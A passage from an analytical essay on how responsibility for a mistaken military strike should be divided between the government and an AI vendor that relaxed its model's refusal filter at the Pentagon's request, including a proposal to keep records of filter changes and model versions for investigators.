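Emil Michael holds that Congress and the executive, not a company, should set the limits on military AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has similarly told his staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions". On this view, the government should also answer for the results, since it asked for the change, accepted the model and chose the target.

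Holding the government solely responsible gives the clearest answer in the water-company case, and mostly the right one, because only the government could see the images, the target list and the commander's order. But this works only if the government accepts responsibility, and for months after Minab it had not publicly done so. The government also can't properly answer for a side effect that the vendor discovered and did not disclose. The government can therefore be solely responsible for the strike while the vendor has a duty to disclose what it knows.

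### Should the vendor share responsibility?

A vendor that alters its model at a customer's request knows the customer wants answers to questions the public model refuses, and only the vendor knows exactly how it changed the model. That seems enough to make it responsible for doing the work competently and reporting the results honestly.

It is much less clear that the vendor shares responsibility for the strike itself. If the out-of-date report caused the mistake, the adjusted model only repeated an error in the Pentagon's own records, and an analyst without AI might have chosen the same building. If careless retraining had made the model worse at reading images, the vendor's share would be much larger. The vendor relaxed a filter in both cases, so that fact alone does not settle how responsible it is.

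Employees who object to such changes on moral grounds may reject this distinction because they think the company should not help choose targets at all. Their objection is a reason to refuse the contract, but it doesn't help determine who caused a particular death once the company has signed.

### Khlaaf's objection to private limits

Heidy Khlaaf told Biddle that decisions about targeting and guardrails in war belong to states, not companies. Her argument fits the law on precautions well, because the attacking force has the duty to verify the water company's building, and a vendor's filter could never have fulfilled that duty.

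But a model always includes its developer's choices. The vendor made one choice when it trained the standard model to refuse, and another when it decided how to make the adjusted model refuse less. If the Pentagon removed the vendor's filter, no state safeguard would automatically replace it. Following Khlaaf's view would have helped in this case only if the Pentagon had added its own check, such as a rule that two people confirm each building from recent images, or had decided the model was unfit for the task.

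### When responsibility falls between the parties

Everyone in the water-company case can point to someone else. The vendor did what the customer asked, and the procurement office assumed testers would find any fault. The analyst assumed the model had checked the building, and the commander assumed the analyst had. Palantir responded to Minab similarly, by pointing to the government's data.

After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the matter said it had already caught some. This suggests that somebody could have built the check earlier if a contract or an order had assigned the work. It doesn't prove that Palantir was legally at fault, since companies often improve a product after an accident.

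The accountability gap is narrower than people sometimes claim. The state remains responsible for an unlawful strike even if no individual is guilty, and some accidents happen without anyone deserving punishment. But there may be no person with a duty to prevent the mistake, and no court in which the victims' families can recover compensation. Assigning responsibility for the checks before a strike would do more to fix the first problem than any theory of blame. Congress would have to fix the second by creating a right to compensation.

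### What a record of filter changes would add

A record of who asked for the change, who approved it and what the tests showed would bear on all three of *Boyle*'s conditions. A vendor could use it to prove that an official had approved a specific change and received a warning, while the families' lawyers could use it to show that the request was vague or that the vendor gave no warning. If the record also named the people who received the test results, investigators could tell whether the commander knew about the model's errors.

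The record would be far more useful if the Pentagon also kept the analyst's conversation and both versions of the model. Investigators could then send the same question to each version 100 times. The standard model might refuse 97 times, while the adjusted one might name the water company's building 60 times. Investigators could next correct the out-of-date report and ask the adjusted model again. If it now names the building only four times, the old report was the main cause. If it still names it 55 times, the model was misreading the images, and testing a version retrained in some other way could help show whether the adjustment caused the misreading.

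This test depends on somebody keeping the old versions. Under Hegseth's 30-day target for new models, the version used in a strike could be out of service before an investigation starts. The record also can't show whether the analyst looked at the newer images, or whether the commander had time to ask. Investigators would need to interview both, and the families might see the answers only if the government released them.
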